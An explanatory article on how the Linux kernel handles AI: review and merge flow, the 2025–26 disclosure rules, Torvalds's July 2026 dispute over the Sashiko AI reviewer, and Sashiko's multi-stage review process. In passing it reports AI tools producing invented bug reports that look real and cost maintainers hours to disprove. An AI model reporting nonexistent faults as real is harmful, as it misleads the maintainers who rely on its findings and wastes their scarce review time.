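# Linus Torvalds's July 2026 rejection of anti-AI positions in Linux kernel code review

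## How changes get into the Linux kernel

In July 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, told other Linux developers by email that the project would not take a stand against AI. He invited people who disagreed to leave, or to fork Linux (copy the code and develop it separately). The argument was about Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to Linux. Tom's Hardware reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* that the developer Laurent Pinchart wanted someone to triage Sashiko's comments before contributors received them, and that Roman Gushchin of Google, one of Sashiko's creators, replied that this would undermine the tool's usefulness.

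Strictly speaking, Linux is a kernel, the layer of an operating system that shares the processor, memory and attached devices among running programs. Android phones run it, as do most web servers, all the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and many routers, televisions and cars. A fault in the kernel can crash those machines or open them to attack, so kernel developers spend much of their effort reviewing each other's changes before accepting them.

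Torvalds began the project in 1991. About 2,000 people contribute each year, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, and only Torvalds can merge changes into the mainline, the official version that everyone else copies. In the July message, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) excerpted on his blog, Torvalds called himself the "top-level maintainer". But he personally selects few of the changes. Of the more than 9,500 in version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he directly chose 112, or a little over 1%.

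The rest reached him through other maintainers. The kernel consists of subsystems (networking, memory management, video devices and so on), and most have a maintainer who decides which changes to accept. That maintainer may also take changes collected by the maintainers of smaller areas. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust, and it rarely has more than two or three links. Torvalds sometimes looks closely at the changes he receives this way, but he usually relies on the subsystem maintainers not to send him bad code.

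Subsystems also set many of their own practices, and by the spring of 2026 these included AI review. In a May reply under the subject *Stop false review statements*, Pinchart quoted a developer of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, who said that using Sashiko was a decision for each subsystem and that this had "strong historical precedence".

### From an email to the mainline

A patch is a proposed change to the code. It contains the lines to remove, the lines to add, and an explanation of why. Authors send patches by email, as plain text in the body of the message, so that reviewers can quote lines and comment underneath. According to *Submitting patches* in the Linux kernel documentation, each patch should contain one logical change that a reviewer can verify. Larger pieces of work go out as a numbered series, with no more than about 15 patches at a time. Before posting, authors run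 one script that checks coding style and another that lists the people and mailing lists to copy.

The July dispute took place on the mailing list of the media subsystem, which covers cameras, television receivers, video codecs and remote controls. Its developers rewrote their rules in 2026, and Chehab set out the new route in *docs: media: update maintainer-entry-profile*. A patch goes to the media list, where Patchwork, a web tool that tracks patches and their status, picks it up. A maintainer then takes charge of the patch and keeps its status current. "Changes Requested" means the author should send a new version, "Superseded" means a newer version has arrived, and "Rejected" means the idea is unacceptable altogether. A maintainer who turns down a patch should also write to the author to explain why.

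Bots also check the patch and may email the author about problems. The author must fix each one or explain why it is a false positive before the patch can move on. Media developers were therefore already used to receiving machine-generated reports that no human had screened. This may be only a partial precedent for AI review, because an author can usually confirm or dismiss a compile error or failed test quickly, while answering a paragraph of prose about a possible timing bug probably takes longer.

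Human review comes next and continues until there are "no open issues or unresolved or conflicting feedback from anyone". "Anyone" could be read to include an AI reviewer. Under that reading, a wrong AI comment can hold up a good patch until somebody answers it.

A camera driver from the summer of 2026 illustrates the work involved. A driver is kernel code that operates a particular piece of hardware. Niklas Söderlund was adding support for the image processor in a family of Renesas car chips, the component that turns raw sensor data into a usable picture. In mid-May he was discussing version 8 of the series, which had 14 patches. On 3 June Jacopo Mondi (2026) was still reviewing the second patch in a reply on *Add framework to support Dreamchip RPPX1 ISP*. The recipients included Pinchart, whom the Linux kernel documentation's earlier *Media Subsystem Profile* listed as the maintainer of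 media controller drivers.

Version 10 followed in June. On 30 July Söderlund (2026) posted version 11, *media: Add support for R-Car ISP using Dreamchip RPPX1 ISP*, which had 13 patches that touched 50 files and added 6,077 lines. He reported that the code passed the media subsystem's standard compliance test and another test suite for the functions it enabled. He said he had also tried it with libcamera, a library that applications use to operate cameras.

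By mid-August the driver was in the media developers' own copy of the kernel. On 19 August, in *Late fixes for rppx1*, Mondi (2026) passed on two corrections by another developer, Linmao Li. Together they added one line to one file and changed one line in another. At least two faults had therefore survived eleven versions, several months of expert review and a passing test suite. Small missed faults like these are the main practical argument for adding another reviewer, whether human or AI.

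Mondi's message was a pull request, in which a maintainer asks someone further up the chain to take a batch of finished patches. It went to Mauro Carvalho Chehab and Hans Verkuil, who maintain the media subsystem as a whole. Under them are maintainers of the shared frameworks that many drivers use, and maintainers of individual drivers. Some of these maintainers can also merge patches into the media tree directly, an experiment that the 2026 rules introduced. The Linux kernel documentation's *Media Committers* requires another media maintainer to endorse a patch by name before its author can merge it.

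Chehab then sends the collected media changes to Torvalds. On 18 June, for example, Torvalds accepted the media updates for version 7.2 (Torvalds, 2026, *Merge tag 'media/v7.2-1'*). The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'media/v7.0-2'* records a batch for version 7.0 that held 307 commits, which are changes saved in the project's permanent history. Nobody in Torvalds's position could read that much from every subsystem line by line, so most of the careful reading has to happen on lists like the media one.

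### The release cycle

A new kernel version comes out every two or three months. Each cycle opens with a merge window of about two weeks, when Torvalds accepts new features at a rate approaching 1,000 patches a day. He then publishes the first release candidate, -rc1, and accepts little besides fixes for the next six to ten weeks. A new candidate appears about once a week until the kernel seems stable, usually somewhere between -rc6 and -rc9. In a typical cycle, the merge window for version 5.4 opened after the release of 5.3 on 15 September 2019 and closed with -rc1 on 30 September. The finished kernel came out on 24 November, after eight candidates. Releases at that time contained about 13,000 changes each.

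Subsystem developers have to work ahead of this calendar. Media developers want new work on the mailing list before -rc5 and stable by -rc6, and they usually add only important bug fixes between -rc6 and the next -rc1. Authors who miss a window wait for the next one, so a late review comment can delay a patch by two months or more, whether or not the comment is correct.

After a release, a separate stable team issues updates to it. The team takes patches that fix significant bugs and that Torvalds has already merged for the next version. Some versions get this support for years, and many products ship those versions.

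### The licence and the two signatures

Linux is free and open-source software (FOSS), which anyone may use, study, change and share. It is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2). Anyone who distributes a modified kernel must make the source code available under the same terms, a condition called copyleft. The Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction* explains that contributions must come under a compatible licence. *AI in Linux* (DeVault, 2026), a critical essay on Torvalds's July message, points out that copyleft pushes companies to contribute their drivers to the mainline kernel instead of keeping them private. The GPLv2 also gives dissatisfied developers the legal right to fork the kernel.

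Every patch carries at least one line that begins "Signed-off-by:", followed by a name and an email address. By adding this line, a person certifies the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. They certify that they wrote the patch, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence permits them to submit it, or that they received it from someone who made the same certification and have not modified it. Kernel developers don't accept anonymous contributions. Each maintainer who passes the patch along adds another such line, so the finished change includes a record of who handled it.

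A reviewer who gives a patch the "Reviewed-by:" tag declares that they have carried out a technical review, have sent any concerns to the author and are satisfied with the response. They also declare that the patch is worthwhile and "free of known issues which would argue against its inclusion". Because the tag covers known issues, if an AI tool posts ten possible faults, a conscientious reviewer has to settle, or at least dismiss, all ten before giving it.

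A sign-off and a review tag both rest on a named person's reputation. The "Acked-by:" tag records approval less formally, and maintainers often use it for patches that touch their area but that someone else merges.

### Why reviewers are scarce

In the Linux kernel documentation's guide for newcomers, the kernel developers write, "Code review is a tiring and time-consuming process, and reviewers sometimes get grumpy." Patch authors should expect comments within two or three weeks and wait at least one week before asking again. Most maintainers also have day jobs in which merging other people's patches may not be the top priority. Chehab warns that traffic in the media subsystem is high and a review can take a while. Authors who have heard nothing for a couple of weeks may send a reminder or ask other developers to review or test the patch.

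Recruiting more maintainers is slow. A media developer who wants Patchwork access, which gives them a say over which patches are ready, must have been active in the kernel community for some time and shown that they can give thorough and constructive reviews. An existing maintainer must then nominate them, and both Chehab and Verkuil must trust them. These conditions are sensible because the job depends largely on judgement, but they mean that the number of patches can rise much faster than the number of people qualified to review them.

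The shortage of maintainers' time, the scarcest labour in the project, supports both sides of the July argument. A tool can save that time by catching mistakes before a maintainer reads the patch, but it can also use it up by raising false alarms. A rule that a maintainer must check the tool's output first takes up time too.

### What AI does in kernel work

The AI systems in this dispute are built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write prose and code. An AI agent is a program that lets an LLM carry out a task in several steps. For example, the LLM might search the code, open another file based on the results, run a test and then write its answer.

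Kernel developers use LLMs in three main ways, and people often run them together.

LLMs can write patches or help people write them. DeVault counted just over 1,200 commits between September 2025 and 23 July 2026 with an "Assisted-by" line, which discloses the use of a tool, usually an LLM. If releases are still about the size they were in 2019, that is roughly 2% of the changes merged in that period. The count excludes commits with undisclosed LLM use.

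LLMs can also review patches written by people or other LLMs. Sashiko does this, and the July dispute was about this use of LLMs. DeVault explains why it caused more friction than AI-written code had. Developers who dislike LLMs can choose not to write patches with one, but they can't so easily avoid an AI review of their own work, because contributors are increasingly expected to respond to such reviews. The ext4 developer whom Pinchart quoted saw nothing new in this and grouped Sashiko with Coverity and the Zero-day bot, closed-source checking tools that kernel developers have used for years.

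The remaining use is to find bugs in code that is already in the kernel. Somebody points an LLM at existing files and reports what it finds, with no new patch to review. By May 2026 so many people were doing this that Torvalds, though he praised the tools, complained that a flood of AI reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as GamingOnLinux reported in *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026).

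Ted Ts'o, a longtime kernel developer, noted that neural networks were helping to pick out bug fixes for the long-term stable kernels as early as 2018. He argued that anyone who wanted to ban all code built with AI-assisted tools would have to go back to the kernel in Debian 8, a Linux distribution from 2015. LWN, a Linux news site, chose his remark as its *Quote of the week* (2026).

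## Torvalds and the kernel's rules on AI, 2024 to June 2026

Torvalds answered questions about AI on stage for two years before kernel developers wrote any rules on it. The questions usually came from Dirk Hohndel, who interviews him at Linux Foundation conferences. In Japan in December 2023, Hohndel asked whether he expected people to submit AI-written code to the kernel. Torvalds said yes, and guessed that some were already doing it on a small scale. He wasn't very worried that LLMs would invent faulty code, since human developers were "doing just fine at making mistakes" without them.

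His tone was more dismissive in 2024. At a conference in Seattle that April, he joked that an AI model might replace him and suggested waiting ten years before drawing conclusions. That autumn in Vienna, he made his best-known remark on the subject, telling the technology outlet TFiR that the AI industry was "90 percent marketing and 10 percent reality". He said he would mostly ignore it until that changed, and he thought real uses might appear in about five years. Sourav Rudra collected these remarks in an article for It's FOSS, *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It*.

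In November 2025 Torvalds told Hohndel at a conference in Korea that he was "fairly positive" about vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and an LLM writes it. He meant this for people learning to program, not for anything important. He compared it to typing in programs from computer magazines as a child.

A month later, Torvalds discussed LLMs in kernel development at Open Source Summit Japan. Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN and maintains the kernel's documentation, reported the conversation in LWN's *Leading items* for 25 December 2025. Torvalds said he hated the hype around LLMs but believed in the tools. He was interested in using them for kernel maintenance, but not yet for writing kernel code. Several companies had projects in which LLMs checked patches for problems, and he hoped such tools would become an important part of kernel development in the coming years. He said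 compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, had made development about 1,000 times faster, and that machine learning might add another factor of ten, which he didn't consider a revolution. In July 2026, at a conference in Mumbai, he admitted that the tenfold figure had been a guess.

### The 2025 argument over disclosure

Other kernel developers had by then spent half a year arguing about LLMs that write patches. The argument grew out of a June 2025 talk by Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable kernels, about his use of LLMs in kernel work. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) covered the talk. An LLM had generated one of Levin's patches, which surprised several developers, including the maintainer who had accepted it.

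Two proposals followed, and *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes the reaction to both. David Alan Gilbert wanted a "Generated-by" line in any patch produced by a tool. His proposal covered both LLMs and older tools such as Coccinelle, which developers use to make the same edit across many files. Levin preferred the existing "Co-developed-by" line and wrote configuration files with instructions for coding assistants.

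Some developers thought both men should have waited until the kernel had rules for contributors. Vlastimil Babka called Levin's patches premature. He feared that if the kernel shipped configuration files for AI assistants before it had rules for people, contributors would conclude that the files took care of everything. Lorenzo Stoakes, then at Oracle, asked for an official AI policy. David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who couldn't explain their own patches and would feed his review questions back to the LLM. He pointed to QEMU, a related project that emulates computer hardware, which had essentially banned LLM-generated contributions.

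The main argument against a ban was that nobody could enforce one. Kees Cook said so directly, and Mark Brown expected people to use the tools silently whatever the rules were. Brown therefore wanted to encourage openness, so that reviewers could take the use of these tools into account. The argument against a ban seems right, but it also applies to a disclosure rule. Reviewers can't reliably tell LLM code from human code, so either rule would mostly bind honest contributors.

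Developers then disagreed about where a disclosure should go. Konstantin Ryabitsev wanted it in the cover letter that introduces a patch series. Jakub Kicinski thought the information mattered only during review, and that putting tool names in the permanent history was "free advertising". Most of the others wanted a permanent record. Cook thought it might one day be necessary to find every patch that a particular tool had made. Steve Rostedt hoped to spot patterns in a tool's bugs. Laurent Pinchart, who would start the July 2026 argument over Sashiko, said that a standard line would help trace copyright problems. Hildenbrand and Ryabitsev suggested "Assisted-by", the name the kernel eventually adopted.

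They also couldn't agree on how much AI help contributors needed to disclose. Levin asked whether code completion, where an editor suggests the rest of a line, counted. Rostedt proposed a rule of thumb that contributors must disclose any algorithm an AI created for them.

There was more agreement about responsibility. Levin pointed out that people, not AI systems, send patches, and that the person who signs off on a patch answers for it. Al Viro wanted every patch to come from somebody who could handle "active questioning" about it. Corbet doubted that this would comfort maintainers much. For years they had been receiving patches from people who didn't understand them, despite rules against it, and LLMs made such patches easier to produce.

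### The Maintainers Summit

On 10 December 2025, about 30 senior kernel developers met in Tokyo for the annual Maintainers Summit, and AI was the first topic. Levin listed the points he considered settled: a person must be accountable for every patch, purely machine-generated patches are unwelcome, maintainers may refuse AI-assisted work, and contributors should disclose their tools in some way.

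Torvalds thought the group was too focused on LLMs that write code. Little of that had happened in the kernel yet, so he considered the problems hypothetical. According to LWN's *Leading items* for 18 December 2025, he was much more interested in review. Andrew Morton, another senior maintainer, had recently shown him an AI patch review that he called "stunning". The tool had found everything Torvalds had objected to, and a few more problems. He said that developers had complained for years about a lack of reviewers, and that LLMs might solve that. He also expected that LLMs would eventually submit kernel code, and that maintainers would then need automated help to review it all.

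Others in the room had similar stories. Alexei Starovoitov said that about 60% of the reviews from automated tools at Meta were good, and another 20% had some good points. Jens Axboe had given three human reviewers a five-line patch with a reversed condition, and they all missed the mistake. He then gave it to an AI tool, which found it. These were anecdotes from people who already liked the tools. Shuah Khan noted that most of this work was going on inside companies.

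LWN's reporter raised the risk of dependence, comparing the AI tools to BitKeeper, a proprietary program for tracking changes that kernel developers had relied on until they abruptly lost access to it 20 years earlier. Torvalds called this a "non-argument". If the AI tools disappeared, he said, developers would be back where they were now, and in the meantime they should enjoy the technology industry's willingness to waste billions of dollars on them. This assumes that people will keep reviewing code themselves while the tools are available. That may be wrong, since Starovoitov told the meeting soon afterwards that a three-day outage of his subsystem's AI reviewer "felt devastating".

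Torvalds saw no need for a special disclosure line, since contributors could mention tools in the changelog, the explanation that goes into the permanent history with each patch. He told the group it was overthinking the problem and should encourage disclosure without making hard rules. Ted Ts'o added that some people would lie anyway. Levin replied that the tools would comply, because an LLM that reads the kernel's documentation tends to follow it. Dan Williams proposed testing this with a rule that every changelog must mention leprechauns. By the end, Levin planned to write documentation telling LLM tools to add an Assisted-by line, and said he wouldn't try to enforce it.

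### "Zero point" in talking about slop

These discussions led to two documents, which press reports have sometimes treated as one. Levin wrote the one on coding assistants. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, produced the other, which covers tool-generated content in general. Torvalds's January outburst was about the board's document.

Dave Hansen of Intel posted the board's draft in November 2025. It treated AI as a more sophisticated version of tools that developers already used. Torvalds agreed but wanted to go further, as Leemhuis (2025) reported in *Linux: AI Guidelines for Kernel Developers Under Discussion*. The draft exempted simple tools, such as find-and-replace, from disclosure. Torvalds thought developers should document their use of those tools just as carefully, and pointed to old patches where developers had done so. He thought AI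 was special only because of the hype and money around it.

Hansen posted a third version on 6 January 2026. Stoakes objected that LLMs were different from other tools. He said maintainers were seeing more and more "slop" (careless machine-made patches), and that calling LLMs "just another tool" meant pretending the kernel was immune to the harm they did elsewhere. Torvalds replied on 7 January that Stoakes's position was the silly one. He saw "*zero* point in talking about AI slop" in documentation, because documentation was for "good actors" and people who send slop don't label it. He wanted kernel documents to treat AI as just a tool, because he didn't want them to become an "AI statement" that sided with either people who expected disaster or those who expected a revolution.

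Torvalds was objecting to kernel documents that take a position on AI. PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* reported this as a wish for documentation not to mention AI, but the kernel soon had a document with AI in its title.

Stoakes replied that he expected the press to announce that the kernel now accepted AI patches, and that he feared an influx of bad ones. He also wanted a text that maintainers could point to when they rejected a series. Torvalds's objection does little to weaken this second reason, because a rule against slop can save maintainers from having to argue with the people who send it, even though it won't deter them.

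On 8 January Stoakes proposed a paragraph warning that contributors who generated a patch series automatically should expect extra scrutiny, that maintainers would not tolerate "slop", and that a submission might be rejected outright if its contributor couldn't understand and defend it. Levin asked him to define slop, and noted that people were already told in the kernel's introductory guide to understand the code they changed. The thread ran to 74 messages.

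The guidelines entered the documentation on 20 January. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* includes nearly everything Stoakes asked for in his paragraph except the word. Contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't and submit it anyway, maintainers may reject the series "without detailed review". Heavily automated contributions get proportionally more scrutiny. Torvalds got the framing he wanted, since the guidelines apply to Coccinelle scripts as well as chatbots. Hansen (2026), in *Documentation: Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, described them as containing no fundamentally new rules.

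Under these guidelines, a contributor should disclose a function that a chatbot wrote, a file that an assistant drafted and a person cleaned up, or a changelog that a tool wrote or translated. Spelling corrections, simple completion and reformatting are exempt. Maintainers can treat a tool-assisted patch like any other, ask for more testing, put it behind human-written work in the queue, or refuse it.

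Shortly after the January exchange, Torvalds published AudioNoise, a hobby project for audio effects. He wrote much of it himself, mostly in C, but had Google's Antigravity, a programming tool with built-in AI, write the visualizer in Python. A faulty visualizer would do little harm, so using AI for it fits what he had said in Korea about vibe coding, but it is weak evidence of what he would accept in the kernel.

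### The rules for coding assistants

Levin's document started as a patch, *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, that added 72 lines, most of them in a new page and a few in the README. In it, Levin told any LLM reading the README that it "MUST read and follow" the new page before contributing. Corbet said he would apply the patch if nobody screamed. About two weeks later he reported that nobody had, and applied it. The document shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel* reported.

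The page as it stood in Linux 7.1, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, is short enough to go through in full.

AI tools must follow the same guides as everyone else on the development process, coding style and submitting patches, and LLM-assisted patches are not held to a lower standard.

**Licence compliance.** All code must be compatible with version 2 of the GPL, and files must carry the right SPDX identifier, a standard label that names the licence. The page gives no way to check whether an LLM has reproduced somebody else's code. In 2025, Michal Hocko asked how a maintainer could know this, and Levin answered that the submitter's sign-off covers it. The submitter usually can't know either, so the rule makes submitters responsible for the risk but does little to reduce it.

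Under the kernel's rules, "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags," and only a human can certify the Developer's Certificate of Origin. This is the firmest rule on the page and probably the easiest to follow, because a patch can't be accepted unless a person puts their own name on it.

The person who submits a patch must review all its AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing requirements, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility for the contribution. This responsibility comes with the sign-off, as it does for code written by hand. Rudra's chronology wrongly attaches it to the Assisted-by line.

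**Attribution.** Contributions "should" include an Assisted-by line with the AI tool's name and model version, followed by any specialised analysis tools. The page's example is "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Contributors leave out basic tools such as compilers and editors.

All of this concerns people who contribute patches with an LLM's help, not LLMs that comment on other people's patches, as Sashiko does. In the spring of 2026, a kernel developer could therefore look up how to label a patch that an LLM had helped write, but not whether they had to answer an LLM's review of it.

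Kernel developers later added a nine-step procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs, and it was in the kernel's documentation by September 2026. The assistant must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, and stop if the bug proves not to be real. It must then write a fix, test it and state what it couldn't test. It may not send anything itself, and a person has to review the result and submit it.

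### What the Assisted-by line can and can't show

Drew DeVault's count of just over 1,200 tagged commits by July 2026 is best read as a minimum, because it misses undisclosed LLM use and some contributors who followed the rule. In July 2026, Corbet (2026) wrote in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by lines from patches before applying them.

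The size of the gap is unknown, but there is good reason to think it isn't small. Disclosing an LLM gives maintainers grounds to review the patch later, examine it harder or refuse it, all of which the January guidelines allow, and a contributor can avoid this by keeping quiet. One reply to Corbet on the kernel developers' social network made the same point, saying that people will be less open about using LLMs if the line counts against a patch.

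Growth in the count is also hard to interpret. The line became official only in early 2026, so a rise could mean that more people were using LLMs, or just that more LLM users had heard of the rule. The line also has the same form whether an LLM wrote a whole driver or one test. To show the difference, Ryabitsev got his own assistant to add a note such as "[design, codegen, tests]" after the line, which he found fairly easy.

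Kernel developers instead made the line less informative. On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed replacing the tool's name and version with the single word "LLM", because naming products gave proprietary software companies free advertising. Kicinski had made the same complaint the year before. Corbet was nervous about setting policy by himself, so he asked the Technical Advisory Board whether it agreed and whether the change would persuade maintainers to stop removing the lines. Hildenbrand and Mauro Carvalho Chehab, one of the two media maintainers, approved. The shorter form was in the documentation by September. Cook had wanted the line so that people could search for one model's patches, which they can't do if every line says "LLM".

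By 5 November the attribution section had disappeared from the Linux kernel documentation page, along with the instruction to assistants to add the line. The page still referred readers to the guidelines on tool-generated content, which ask for disclosure in cover letters and changelogs, roughly as Torvalds had suggested at the summit.

### The complaints of May 2026

The amount of work reaching Torvalds rose noticeably in the spring of 2026. When he announced 7.1-rc3, he said that the larger number of patches was not temporary and looked like the new normal. Neowin's *Linus Torvalds declares massive AI-fueled code surges as the new normal* named AI coding tools as a likely cause.

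On 17 May, with 7.1-rc4, Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". People can use this list to report a dangerous bug before attackers learn of it. His complaint was mostly about duplication. Different people ran the same tools on the same code and found the same bugs, and developers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had fixed the bug weeks before. The list's secrecy made this worse because reporters can't see what others have already sent.

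Torvalds concluded that bugs found with AI were "pretty much by definition not secret". If one person's tool can find a bug, an attacker with the same tool probably can too, so handling it in private gains little and creates a lot of duplicated work. The kernel's developers had just merged new documentation on reporting such bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* described this as a switch to a public system. The argument is strong for bugs that any popular tool finds on its first pass, but weaker for a bug that took an expert weeks of guided searching, even if an LLM helped.

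In the announcement that GamingOnLinux reprinted, Torvalds also asked people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation, write a patch, and add something to what the AI had done. He wanted them to assume that somebody else had found the same bug, and not to be the "drive-by" kind of person who sends in a report "with no real understanding".

This is close to Pinchart's request in July that a person check Sashiko's comments before patch authors received them. Both arguments are over who should check whether an AI's finding is real. With a bug report, the choice is between the outsider who reports it and an overworked maintainer, while with Sashiko it was between the patch's author and a volunteer from the subsystem. Torvalds could consistently want reporters to check their own findings without wanting maintainers to check Sashiko's.

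Torvalds also complained in May that one of the month's release candidates, which should have contained little besides important fixes, had grown too large because of what he called pointless pull requests. Much of the excess came from AI-assisted bug hunting and consisted of trivial fixes that could have waited for the next version. He said he would be "a bit more hardnosed" about accepting such requests from then on. Even correct fixes can cause trouble at this stage, because someone has to review them and every late change risks breaking something else.

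Torvalds discussed the change with Hohndel on 20 May, in a keynote at Open Source Summit North America in Minneapolis. He said he had been able to report smooth sailing and steady progress for about 20 years, but then "about half a year ago, things changed". The last two releases each had about 20% more commits than the kernel had seen for many years. *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Torvalds's first explanation did not involve AI. He thought companies were rushing to get code into 7.0 because it was a round number, as they had with 6.0. That doesn't easily explain why 7.1 was also large.

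In the same conversation he complained about people who boast that AI wrote "99 percent" of their code. He said this made him angry because they never credit compilers, which by the same logic write effectively all of it.

### How much Torvalds changed his mind

Rudra's account of a conversion, in which Torvalds went from calling AI mostly marketing to telling its critics to leave, is partly right. In 2024 Torvalds planned to ignore AI and expected to wait about five years for real uses. A little over a year later, having seen the tools get better, he was praising an AI review of a patch and hoping that such reviews would become a normal part of kernel work.

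The 2024 remark is weaker evidence of earlier hostility than it looks, because it was about the industry and Torvalds had accepted a year before that AI-written code would reach the kernel. Maintainers had already merged some LLM-generated code in 2025, contrary to Rudra's claim that the kernel "stayed off limits" to AI while Torvalds was experimenting with AudioNoise. That winter, Torvalds maintained that existing rules could handle such code.

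Torvalds's dislike of AI hype hardly changed. He mocked the marketing in 2024, said he hated the hype in December 2025, and was angry about the "99 percent" claims in May 2026, though by then he was recommending the tools. He also consistently blamed bad AI output on people using the tools badly, including those who sent slop in January and the drive-by reporters in May.

Torvalds did become more concerned about AI's drawbacks. At the summit in December 2025, he had dismissed the problems of LLM-written code as hypothetical. By May 2026, AI-generated bug reports had swamped the security list, and AI-assisted fixes were arriving at the wrong time. In Mumbai in July, he said it could take hours to find out that a reported bug didn't exist, because an invented report can look just like a real one.

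He also became more willing to rely on written rules. In January he had called it naive to think that documentation could solve the slop problem, but in May he told people to read the documentation. These positions are compatible if most of the May reporters were what he had called good actors, people who meant to help and didn't know that twenty others had reported the same bug.

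## How Sashiko reviews a kernel patch

Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko to kernel developers on 17 March 2026, two months after the guidelines on tool-generated content entered the documentation. He and his colleagues at Google had worked on it for several months, according to *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026). They wrote it from scratch, mostly with Google's own AI coding tool, and named it after a Japanese style of stitching that reinforces worn cloth. Gushchin and Eric Brewer, a Google vice-president, later justified the project in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (2026) by arguing that code review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, so AI that writes code doesn't speed them up by itself.

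Sashiko's prompts, the written instructions and background that the LLM receives along with a patch, began with the work of Chris Mason, a Meta engineer best known for creating the Btrfs file system. Mason had been working on prompts for kernel review since before Sashiko's launch, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Developer Chris Mason's New Initiative*. The developers of BPF, which runs small programs safely inside the kernel, already received emailed AI reviews that used his prompts. Gushchin first tried Mason's prompts nearly unchanged, but found it hard to keep Sashiko stable. He then wrote a new multi-stage procedure, which he said raised the discovery rate by almost 10%. Mason told the list that he was "fully supportive".

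The Linux Foundation now owns Sashiko. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which isn't copyleft, unlike the kernel's GPL. Google pays for all the computing and model use behind the public service, according to Sashiko's "About" page. At launch the service ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary Google model, so Corbet (2026) didn't consider it truly a free-software solution in *Development tools*. Since August 2026 a budget for Meta's LLMs has also paid for kernel patch reviews, with several models checking each patch, as Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*.

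### From patch to report

Sashiko monitors the public archive of the kernel mailing lists. When a patch series appears, the program applies it to a working copy of the kernel so the LLM can read the changed files and the code around them. It may also send the LLM related commits from the project's history.

Many kernel bugs aren't visible in the patch alone. A new line may be safe only if every caller of its function already holds a particular lock, and those callers may be in other files. Ian Rogers, who helped the Sashiko team and posts as irogers, said that tools of this kind mostly rely on plain text search to check this. Sashiko can also use semcode, an index of the code that shows which functions call which.

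In the same conversation, an outside developer who had tried Sashiko noted that it gave the LLM only very limited tools. He would have liked it to build the kernel before and after the patch and write an input that triggered the suspected bug. Without such a test, a person has to read the code to check whether a reported bug exists.

The review itself has eleven stages, which the developers list in Sashiko's README. The first seven look for faults.

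1. The LLM works out the main goal of the patch and looks for design flaws, including changes that would break the interface between the kernel and ordinary programs.
2. It compares the code with the author's description and looks for missing pieces, undocumented side effects and misuse of other code's interfaces.
3. It traces how the code would run, looking for logic errors, missing checks on returned values, unhandled errors and counts that are off by one.
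4. It checks the handling of resources. Typical faults are memory that the kernel never releases, releases twice or uses after releasing.
5. It examines locking and timing. Two tasks may wait for each other forever, for example, or change the same data at once.
6. It audits security, looking for reads and writes outside a buffer, leaks of information, and gaps between checking a value and using it.
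7. For drivers and other hardware code, it checks how the software accesses the device's registers and shares memory with it.
8. It merges duplicate and overlapping findings.
9. It compares the remaining concerns with those that earlier stages dismissed, and keeps only the ones that survive a check against the code.
10. It verifies what is left, removes false positives and estimates how severe each problem is.
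11. It writes the confirmed findings as a polite email reply, with comments under the relevant lines of the patch.

The ninth stage deals with contradictions. Suppose the locking stage flags a possible case of two tasks changing a list at the same time, but the stage that traces execution has already found that a lock prevents this. The LLM then has to recheck the code and decide which finding is correct.

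Sashiko's developers compare the procedure to a team of specialised reviewers. The comparison is a bit generous, because specialists on a human team know different things, while Sashiko uses a single model by default. A second look can catch a careless reading of the code, but it is probably much less likely to catch a wrong assumption about how a chip behaves, since the same model that made the assumption is checking it.

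*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, analyzes 466 findings from Sashiko's reviews of 406 patch series on the memory management list. He sorted the findings with scripts that searched for characteristic phrases. About 72% concerned the submitted patch, 12% concerned how it interacted with existing code, and 9% described bugs that were in the kernel before the patch. The scripts couldn't classify the rest.

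Of the reviews with findings, 19% mentioned pre-existing bugs, which took up more than a quarter of the text in those reviews on average, or about 19 extra lines. The true share of such reviews may be higher, because the scripts counted a bug as pre-existing only if the report described it that way. The analyst found almost no cases of Sashiko reporting the same pre-existing bug to different authors. He didn't assess whether Sashiko's findings were correct.

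### The subsystem prompts

Some of Sashiko's prompts apply to the whole kernel and others to one subsystem. The general prompts cover matters such as how to judge severity. The subsystem prompts, also called guides, describe facts and invariants (conditions that the code relies on always being true). A guide might explain which lock protects a certain structure. In a discussion that Mason quoted in January, Ts'o said he found Mason's prompts interesting because they documented invariants that nobody had written down elsewhere.

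An LLM wrote most of these guides. Mason mentioned this on 3 April, when Lorenzo Stoakes, who hadn't known, was discussing who should write such material. Mason agreed that people needed to review LLM-generated text very closely, and linked to one of the six memory management guides, openly hoping that Stoakes would start correcting them.

Mason had already improved the BPF prompts by reading developers' replies to AI reviews and editing the prompts by hand. Gushchin wanted to do the same for every other subsystem, but in March Sashiko had no way for developers to mark a comment as useful or wrong. He thought a guide could be a short list of things that are hard to work out from the code, and that a long one might make reviews worse.

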